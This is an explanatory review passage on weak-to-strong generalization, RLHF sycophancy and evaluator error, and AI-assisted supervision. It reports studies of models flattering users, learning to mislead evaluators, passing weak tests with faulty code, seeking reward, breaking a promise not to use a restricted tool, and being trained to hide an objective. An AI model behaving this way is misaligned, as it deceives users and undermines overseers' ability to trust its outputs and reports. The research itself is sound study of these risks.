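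The formula also explains why the linear classifiers that Burns and colleagues trained on SciQ gained so little, since the classifiers could fully represent their supervisors' errors.

### Misfit as a measure of gain

The part of the supervisor's error that the student does not copy appears as misfit, the disagreement between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount of this misfit.

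They assume that the truth *f* is among the functions the student can learn, and that these functions form a *convex* set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Let *g* be the supervisor's scores and *s* the function in the set closest to *g*, which is what the student learns. Now move a small fraction *t* of the way from *s* towards *f*. Convexity keeps the new function in the set, so it can't be closer to *g* than *s* is:

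‖*s* + *t*(*f* − *s*) − *g*‖² ≥ ‖*s* − *g*‖²

Expanding the left side, dividing by *t* and letting *t* shrink to 0 shows that the average of (*f* − *s*)(*s* − *g*) can't be negative. The supervisor's error is

‖*f* − *g*‖² = ‖*f* − *s*‖² + ‖*s* − *g*‖² + 2 × the average of (*f* − *s*)(*s* − *g*)

Since the last term is at least 0,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

This is the inequality from the section on measurement, without its remainder. In the essay example, student X disagrees with its supervisor by 2 points on every essay, so the misfit is 4 and the student's error is 5 − 4 = 1.

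The inequality can fail if the student can't represent the truth, because the student may then be the one that is wrong when it disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles, so that a model with good features supervised one with poor features. Misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost relative to its supervisor. A larger network also lost accuracy as a student when the experimenters cut its pretraining data, which left it with worse features than a small network, and misfit again measured the loss.

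They also tested the result on predicting properties of molecules, where eight small models each supervised a much larger one. The improvement closely tracked the misfit. For one property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, they ranked the supervisors by error minus misfit, and the top-ranked supervisor had trained the most accurate student. But all eight students' errors exceeded this difference by 0.04 to 0.17, so the inequality held only approximately. The ranking also requires the supervisors' true errors, which a developer without an answer key doesn't know.

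### Does a more expressive student copy more?

According to Li and Cai's formula, a student that can represent more can also copy more of its supervisor's errors. If the essay student also gets photographs of the handwriting, it can represent both biases, so its error rises to 5 with either supervisor. If the true score depended partly on handwriting, the photographs would also reduce *A*, and the student's overall error might rise or fall. A student that can represent everything has an *A* of 0 and copies its supervisor perfectly.

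Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, which seems to contradict the formula. But the formula assumes unlimited labels and a student that learns every available pattern equally easily. Real students have limited data and learn some patterns much more easily than others, so they can drop errors that they are able to represent. Several theories describe how this happens.

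### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts with a crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label if it contains neither. A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly by giving weight to only those two words, in which case it learns nothing more.

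A student has more difficulty copying its supervisor's mistakes if it gives the same answer to sentences with the same meaning. Suppose the supervisor wrongly marks "It's incredible how dull this film is" as positive but correctly marks a paraphrase, "This film is horribly dull, truly horrible", as negative. The student gives both sentences the same answer, so it can match only one of these labels. If enough of the wrong labels have correctly labelled paraphrases like this, the student matches more of the supervisor's labels by not copying the errors.

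Their theorem needs two conditions. The student must be *robust*, which means that it gives most items the same answer as most of their neighbours, and the correctly and incorrectly labelled items must be well connected. Let α be the supervisor's error rate among items with the same true label. A number *c* measures the connections: any sizeable group of correctly labelled items, making up a share *x* of them, must have neighbours among more than *cx* of the incorrectly labelled ones. (The theorem needs this only for groups that the student's possible answers can pick out.) For a student that is robust everywhere, the bound is

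student error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5*c*)

The student's error is at most 6.5% if the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, the student disagrees with 10% of the supervisor's labels, and *c* is 0.9. Without the information about neighbours, the bound would be 20%.

Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, with a linear classifier that used features from a pretrained sentence model. On negative reviews containing one of the key words, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% over five training runs. On positive ones, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The estimated value of *c* was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory predicted the difference. These estimates are rough because finding the worst-connected group exactly was computationally infeasible.

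If a long item's neighbours were paraphrases of similar length, the supervisor who marks long items backwards would mislabel them too, and this kind of correction would fail. Short summaries would have correct labels, but they would help only if the student treated an item and its summary alike.

### Fitting every wrong label without copying the rule

A student can match every wrong label in its training data and still classify new items correctly. Wu and Sahai (2024) prove this for an idealised classifier in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. *Benign overfitting* means fitting all the noise in the training data with little harm to later predictions.

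In this model, the supervisor learns from a small number *n* of correct labels and does barely better than guessing on new items. It then labels a much larger set for the student. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so the student could copy the supervisor's rule exactly. But the pattern that determines the right answer stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's.

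The student has more features than labels, so many rules fit the labels perfectly. Training picks the one with the smallest weights. This rule relies most on features that vary strongly, including the one that indicates the correct label, because such features can fit the labels with little weight. It fits the supervisor's mistakes by spreading small adjustments over very many features that vary only weakly. On a new item, these adjustments mostly cancel out.

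Wu and Sahai call the amount of the true signal left in the student's rule its *survival*, and the amount of everything else its *contamination*. The student's accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan(survival / contamination)

which gives 53% if the ratio is 0.1, 75% if it is 1 and 97% if it is 10. As the problem grows, the ratio goes either to 0 or to infinity, depending on whether the number of weak labels is above a threshold. The student ends up either guessing or almost perfectly accurate. In some cases it would have been guessing if it had trained on the supervisor's *n* correct labels instead. The change was more gradual in simulations with 50 correct labels.

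Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor again in two cases, though they haven't proved either. The first is when the weak labels far outnumber the student's features, because the student can then no longer fit each mistake using faint features that barely affect its other predictions. The second is when the supervisor's mistaken rule corresponds to something moderately prominent in the student's features. This case resembles the worry about students that can easily predict human errors.

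*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a student with no built-in advantage over its supervisor. In the simplest case, both are linear regressions with the same *p* features and the same training rule, and the student trains until it fits its labels exactly. The supervisor's errors come from noise in its own training data. A student trained on only *m* labels, with *m* smaller than *p*, can recover only an *m*-dimensional part of the supervisor's rule. If that part contains more of the signal than of the noise, the student is more accurate than its supervisor. With too few labels, the student loses too much of the signal for this to happen. If it has *p* or more labels, they determine the supervisor's rule, and the student copies it.

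The useful range of *m* depends on how noisy the supervisor is and how quickly the features fall off in importance. It can cover every value below *p*, a single interval, or two separate intervals. With two intervals, adding labels can help, then hurt, then help again.

The paper then considers a student with more features than the supervisor. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student copies. If labels are scarcer, the student outperforms the supervisor only when the number of labels falls within a limited range. If features are scarcer, it does so only when it has enough of them, and extra labels help. So a more expressive student doesn't always copy more of the error. The paper notes that the scarce-label case matches *Distillation Scaling Laws*, where language models stopped outperforming their teachers once they had enough of the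 teacher's data.

### When training changes the features

In these theories, the student's features are fixed, but fine-tuning a language model usually changes them. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that learns a new feature from weak labels. Their reward models are small two-layer neural networks, and the true reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in a *d*-dimensional space.

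For each task, pretraining has narrowed the student's search to a smaller space of *s* dimensions that contains the right direction. The supervisor has learned one task well, and training on its scores lets the student find the direction for that task. The number of training steps grows roughly as *s*^1.5 and doesn't depend on *d*. If *d* is 10,000 and *s* is 100, this is about 1,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without the narrowed space, a learner would need at least about 10,000 examples. This makes precise the idea that weak labels can draw out what a model has already partly learned.

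Awano and Suzuki guarantee that the student finds approximately the right direction, but their bound on the student's error is at least as large as the supervisor's error. Their theorem therefore explains how a student can learn a task efficiently from a weak supervisor, but not how the student could outperform the supervisor at it.

They do prove that the student keeps its other skills, as long as enough of its neurons belong to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels can damage skills that depend on similar directions. Much of this difference could come from the choice of inputs rather than the labels, because the student with weak labels trained mostly on inputs from the relevant small space, while the one with correct labels trained on inputs from all *d* dimensions.

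### What unlabelled data can't show

A developer who knows exactly what a student can represent still needs to know the supervisor's errors to calculate ‖*Pe*‖². Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data can't replace this knowledge. They construct two worlds that can't be told apart without correct answers but require opposite choices of supervisor.

Their construction fits the essay example. Each essay is long (+1) or short (−1), neat (+1) or messy (−1), and in the first person (+1) or not (−1), all independently. The student can see length and person, but not neatness. Two new supervisors give these scores, measured from the average:

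- Supervisor 1: 2 × length + person + neatness
- Supervisor 2: −2 × length + person − neatness

In World I, the true score is ½ × length + neatness. In World II, it is the negative of that, so short, messy essays deserve the highest scores.

| Average squared error | World I | World II |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of Supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
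| Student of Supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The essays, the supervisors' scores and the students' scores are the same in both worlds, yet a developer should choose Supervisor 1 in World I and Supervisor 2 in World II. Comparing the models with each other, as CAPA's observed agreement does, can't help the developer choose, because it gives the same result in both worlds.

Mixing the supervisors' scores works better than choosing one. In World I, the best mix gives Supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 and brings the student's error down to 2. The best mix in World II reverses the weights. An equal mix gives an error of 2.25 in either world. Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, no way of choosing the weights can guarantee an error below 2.25 in both worlds.

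How much a student improves on its supervisor is also a poor guide to which supervisor to use. In World I, Supervisor 2's student improves on its supervisor by 3 and Supervisor 1's student does worse than its supervisor by 1, but Supervisor 1's student is still much more accurate.

### How a few clean labels help

A small number of correct labels, which Li and Cai call *anchors*, can settle the choice. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two students' scores, the difference between their errors is

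‖*s*₁‖² − ‖*s*₂‖² − 2 × the average of *f*(*s*₁ − *s*₂)

The developer can calculate everything except the last average, which depends on the true score *f* and which the developer can estimate from anchors. In the example, *s*₁ − *s*₂ is 4 × length and the other two terms cancel, so the developer only needs to know whether long essays tend to deserve higher scores than short ones. An estimate from 25 randomly chosen essays and their true scores identifies the right supervisor about 99% of the time.

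This usually takes far fewer labels than training the student on correct answers. With *k* supervisors to mix, the developer has to estimate at most *k* − 1 quantities, however many features the student has. The expected loss from imperfect weights shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of anchors. With enough anchors, though, training on them alone works better, because it keeps the supervisors' remaining errors out of the student's training.

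Random anchors can miss rare kinds of item. If a supervisor's worst mistakes are on 1% of the items, 100 random anchors have a 37% chance of including none of those items. The developer could then choose the supervisor confidently and still be wrong about them, so deliberately labelling some unusual items may help.

### How close is this to fine-tuning a language model?

Li and Cai's results hold for squared loss and *linear learners*. A linear learner trained on a mix of two supervisors' scores gives the same mix of the answers it would have learned from each separately. A model with fixed features and one trainable linear layer can be a linear learner if the developer keeps the training settings the same for every set of labels. Charikar and colleagues' proof also uses squared loss. It doesn't cover classification or students whose possible functions form a non-convex set, although their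 experiments suggest that the pattern holds more widely.

Language models usually train with a different loss, and fine-tuning can change every layer. A large model can also represent so many patterns that a strict projection would remove almost nothing. When fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, a linear model can approximate it, using features that describe how each weight affects the output. The theory may then be a reasonable guide, but it becomes less reliable as the features change more.

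Even for linear models, the simple formula fails if training shrinks the student's answers towards zero, as a penalty on large weights does. Suppose the true score is 1 and the student always outputs half of the label it is trained on. With a correct label, the student outputs 0.5, but if the supervisor wrongly labels the example 2, the student outputs the correct score of 1. An inherited error can therefore cancel one of the student's own, which can't happen with a projection.

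Squared error is also a poor guide to how many yes-or-no questions a student gets wrong. An inherited bias that lowers the student's probability for the correct answer by 0.2 doesn't change its answer if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but does if it falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data, and they leave open how often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to a student in practice. The experiment by Burns and colleagues with six sets of equally accurate labels doesn't answer this question, because they chose the errors in five of the sets themselves.

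## Do models trained on human feedback learn their evaluators' mistakes?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater's mistake can pass into the reward model and from there into the chatbot. Researchers have evidence for each step, but nearly all of it concerns one kind of mistake, in which raters favour answers that side with the user.

### What do raters prefer?

Sharma and colleagues looked for this bias in Anthropic's public data on which of two responses people found more helpful. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people would prefer a response, other features being equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

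Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which response evaluators preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that agreed with the user would win at most about 56% of otherwise equal comparisons. Users are often right, so preferring a response that agrees with them isn't always a mistake.

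A second experiment used only cases where the user was wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. In each comparison, five crowd-workers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because a reward model had scored each one highest out of 4,096 attempts. The crowd-workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true.

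These crowd-workers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so they had no position to defend in the conversation. Those who chose the sycophantic reply may have already shared the misconception, or the reply may have persuaded them. Asking for their opinion before they read the replies would have distinguished these two cases.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes raters who favour a reply because it matches their own beliefs from raters who favour it because it seems kinder to the user, whatever they believe themselves. The first group passes on its particular false beliefs, while the second passes on a habit of agreeing. A model that learns this habit will agree with opposite claims from different users.

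Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that if raters' own beliefs matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. People rate replies to their own prompts when they use ChatGPT's thumbs-up button or Chatbot Arena, a public website where they enter a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies.

### How does the reward model learn the bias?

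Most reward models give each response a score *r* and turn the difference between two scores into a predicted preference:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores the agreeing reply higher by the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds determines whether the reward favours agreement on a given prompt, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly.

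Counting which reply usually wins can give a different result from averaging the log-odds. Suppose a prompt has one possible correction and ten equally common agreeing replies. Nine of them each beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10, or about −0.09, so on average the reward slightly favours correcting the user.

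Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, and for each question a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies averaged a higher score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture in the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions, but this may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare correction gave no explanation. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

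The same reward model made better choices when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. So the model had information about which replies were true that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. Human raters may not be responsible for all of its bias, because its training data combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness.

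### How does a small bias become a common behaviour?

A weak-to-strong student can repeat a mistake by copying a label, but reinforcement learning can also exaggerate the mistake. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the reply's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. β measures how much weight training gives to reward relative to keeping the model close to where it started.

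Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and that every agreeing reply scores 0.405 higher than every correction, as it would if raters preferred agreement 60% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. The model agrees 65% of the time at β = 5 and about 94% at β = 10, even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement. But if the model almost never agrees with the mistake before training, there is very little for training to amplify.

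Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect with *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks one. They first used replies from a different model to sort prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

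The evidence from Claude 2 is less consistent. Sharma and colleagues measured several forms of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is praising a text more when the user says they like it, and less when they say they don't.
- *Answer sycophancy* is changing a factual answer to suit the user's tentative opinion.
- *Mimicry sycophancy* is repeating a user's mistake, such as naming the wrong poet for a famous poem, without correcting it.

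Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model reduced both mimicry and answer sycophancy. The two tests started from different models and optimised in different ways, so we can't predict what training will do from a reward model's bias alone.

A further test shows roughly how much sycophancy results from the reward model's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies for each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among them. This reduced sycophancy, but on the hardest misconceptions the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With a perfect judge, the figure was about 25% rather than zero, presumably because some sets of replies contained no correction. The perfect judge is the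 equivalent of the ceiling student here, and the reward model's choices account for the other 50 points.

### Does sycophancy begin with human feedback?

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A user's mistaken suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2). When users questioned Claude 1.3's answers, it wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of its reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed. Even so, a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning.

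Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined the earlier stages directly in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These ranged from *base models*, which have only been through pretraining, to the released assistants, which have also been through supervised fine-tuning on example replies and, in some cases, training on preferences.

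In one test, the prompt contained a claim about the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B". Yao and colleagues measured two quantities. The *lead* is how far the model favoured its own answer over B without the claim, and the *push* is how much the claim reduced that lead. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Base models already shifted toward an answer that someone endorsed, and they shifted more for a professor than for a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Some of this shift was not deference, because merely mentioning an option, without endorsing it, produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Later training increased the lead of the model's original answer over the alternative by a factor of roughly two to twenty. Assistants therefore changed their answers less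 often than base models did, even when the claim shifted them just as much. A model that rarely changes its answers may be confident in them and still be influenced by what the user thinks.

The results were different in conversations. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answer. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. When the user named another option, the assistants switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question. For most of these assistants, being confident in the original answer did little to prevent a switch to the named option.

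The models already had this habit of giving way after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, but in the OLMo 2 models the habit grew stronger at each stage. So a model can learn to give way without raters who reward agreement. It could pick up the habit from example replies, for instance if the assistants in them often apologise and change their answers. These tests recorded only the letter the model chose and left out models that reason before answering, so larger and newer systems may behave differently.

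### Persuading evaluators is different from copying them

Besides learning the preferences that raters bring to the task, a model can cause raters to make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning makes models better at convincing people without making the models correct more often.

The study used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and each evaluator had three minutes to decide between two options. In the other, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The 35 evaluators for the stories were experienced readers, and the ten for the programs were students who knew Python. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and weren't told whether the output came from before or after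 the training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they used simple tests in place of a human evaluator. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

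| | Stories, specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. As a control, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

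This isn't error copying in the sense used so far, because someone with three minutes to check a long story has no settled belief about the answer for a model to copy. They form the mistaken belief while reading the argument, which may contain invented quotations or statistics, and a different argument could have led them to the right answer. The programming case is closer to copying, because the model learned a predictable weakness in how people check code. After training, many of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, including tests that had played no part in training. But the evaluators had no false belief about what a correct program should do.

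Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems with the study's training setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the story task, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to be right and can only learn to sound more convincing. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either. Those judges had other help, however, and the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

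Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but the choice of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. When they hid the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

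Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they did little work on the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The human results still show that optimised arguments and programs can mislead careful people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback produces such arguments, because a competent developer would let the reward model read the story. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they accept that training on users' own feedback has given production systems an incentive to mislead people.

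### Do models defer to the people who train them?

To defer to its trainer, a model has to represent what the trainer rewards and act on it, which requires more than absorbing raters' biases. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) suggests distinguishing the two by telling the model about a new bias that its training never rewarded. A model that defers to reward models will start to satisfy the new bias, while one that has only learned particular habits won't change its behavior.

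At Anthropic, Marks and colleagues built a model of the second kind. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as scoring recipes higher for containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, or scoring responses lower for advising someone to see a doctor. They trained the model on fake articles and papers that described these biases as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. After reading about new biases in a news article, it followed those too when answering a question about something else.

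The model did this even when it knew that users wouldn't want the behaviour. But the researchers designed every stage of its training to produce this result, and they trained it to hide its objective. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to pursue mistaken ratings for their own sake, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens by accident. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, have since released a similar model for other researchers to study.

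The most direct measurement on models not built to defer comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of fake documents. In the first set, the *grader*, the system that scores the model's work, rewards a certain style of Python code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The second set swaps the two preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses that style than the second. If the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority instead would have a negative gap.

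Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities only, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The late version's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept the promise than the early version's did.

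They checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained a copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards. For one coding style, this copy had an average grader gap of 86 points. The unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, which is some evidence that a publicly available model defers to the grader, though only on a matter of style.

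Other evidence is less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. However, a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training continued. The post also reports that safety-trained models reasoned more about reward after further capabilities training, but it doesn't study this in depth.

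For factual mistakes, Sharma, Yao, Shapira and their colleagues measured deference to users and to other sources named in the prompt, which is the only kind researchers have shown. The grader experiments concern coding style and broken promises, and the coding-style grader was automated. None of these studies tests whether a model will give a false answer because it expects its human trainers to believe that answer. The two-copy method could be adapted to test this, using documents that attribute opposite beliefs about the same fact to the trainers.

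## Can AI assistance give students a more accurate supervisor?

If models learn their raters' mistakes, a developer can try to remove those mistakes before training starts. While judging, the supervisor gets help from an AI assistant that answers questions, an AI critic that looks for flaws, or two models that argue for opposite answers. The student model then trains on the improved labels as usual.

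How much the student gains depends on which of the supervisor's mistakes the assistant catches. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 300 of 1,000 items, half through random slips and half through one predictable misconception. Catching 100 mistakes of either kind raises label accuracy to 80%. But a student with plenty of data averages out the slips anyway. If it copies the remaining misconception errors, it makes about 150 mistakes when the assistant caught slips and about 50 when the assistant caught misconception errors.

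### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test such help in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability is *sandwiched* between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Like future overseers, they supervise a model that is more capable than they are, but experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

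Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Their participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a dataset of school to professional-level exams. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a roughly 5,000-word story from the QuALITY dataset. The participants' results come from four people and 100 questions for each dataset, while the assistant alone answered more questions.

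| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided. By the PGR formula, with the expert estimate as the ceiling, the assistant closed about 55% of the supervisors' performance gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

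Besides making the final choice, the people learned to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they often asked about each answer option separately, restarting the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

Two features of the experiment favored the method. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real overseers wouldn't, although the participants' accuracy hardly improved over time. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one person from each group of five for doing too well unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), and those two people would have had the least to gain from the assistant.

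The study's model got 57% on MMLU when simply asked. Current models have passed the expert estimate, so these questions no longer work for sandwiching experiments on the best systems. The study's observations about how people use an unreliable assistant are less dated than its scores.

### When the assistant agrees with a mistaken supervisor

Bowman and colleagues observed that the assistant readily accepted corrections. This helped when a participant had spotted a real error, but they also found the assistant "overly deferential at times", going along with participants' misunderstandings. Sharma and colleagues later measured the same tendency in other assistants, whose accuracy fell when a user suggested a wrong answer. If the user is a supervisor producing labels, the assistant's deference also affects the model trained on those labels.

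In this example, a supervisor judges 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no items correctly and tells the assistant each verdict before asking for its view. The assistant's own judgement is right 80% of the time, whether or not the supervisor is right. When they disagree, the supervisor adopts the assistant's answer. The table compares an assistant that always reports its own judgement with one that repeats the supervisor's verdict on a random half of the items.

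| | Independent assistant | Assistant that echoes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the two agree | 620 | 810 |
| Wrong labels among those | 60 | 180 |
| Wrong labels among the other items | 140 | 70 |
| All wrong labels | 200 | 250 |

Even the echoing assistant leaves the supervisor with fewer wrong labels than the original 300, but many more of the remaining errors look trustworthy. A label is right about 90% of the time when the independent assistant agrees with it, but only 78% of the time when the echoing one does. A supervisor who doesn't know about the echoing will be 90% confident in each of the 810 shared verdicts. A developer who keeps only the items on which supervisor and assistant agree, hoping for cleaner data, will end up with three times as many wrong labels as with the independent assistant.

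Misplaced confidence does further damage if the student trains on the supervisor's confidence as well as the label. Suppose two items test the same point, and the supervisor labels one correctly and the other wrongly, each with 60% confidence. The two labels cancel out. But if the assistant's agreement raises the supervisor's confidence in the wrong label to 90%, the average favours the wrong answer by 65% to 35%.

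The student could then become the next assistant. In the worst case, it has copied its labels perfectly, so its own judgement would correct only 120 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, compared with 240 for the first assistant's. If it also echoes the supervisor half the time, the next set of labels corrects 60, and the set after that corrects 30. Total errors rise from 250 to 275 and then to about 288, approaching the 300 that the supervisor would make alone, because each new assistant confirms the supervisor's misconceptions more often. The total would stay at 200 if the assistants never echoed.

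The students in weak-to-strong experiments copied their supervisors less faithfully than this, and a student that keeps some of its own knowledge would slow the decline. But echoing might also rise above half. If the training data includes the supervisor's stated view, that view predicts the final label 81% of the time in this example, and Burns and colleagues showed how readily students repeat a verdict that appears in the prompt. Bowman and colleagues never trained a model on their participants' answers, so their experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

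Bowman and colleagues found that assisted people were more confident. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The combined vote was more overconfident still, because it multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave to each answer, as if their evidence were independent. It reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right, so about 16 wrong answers would have entered a training set marked as almost certain.

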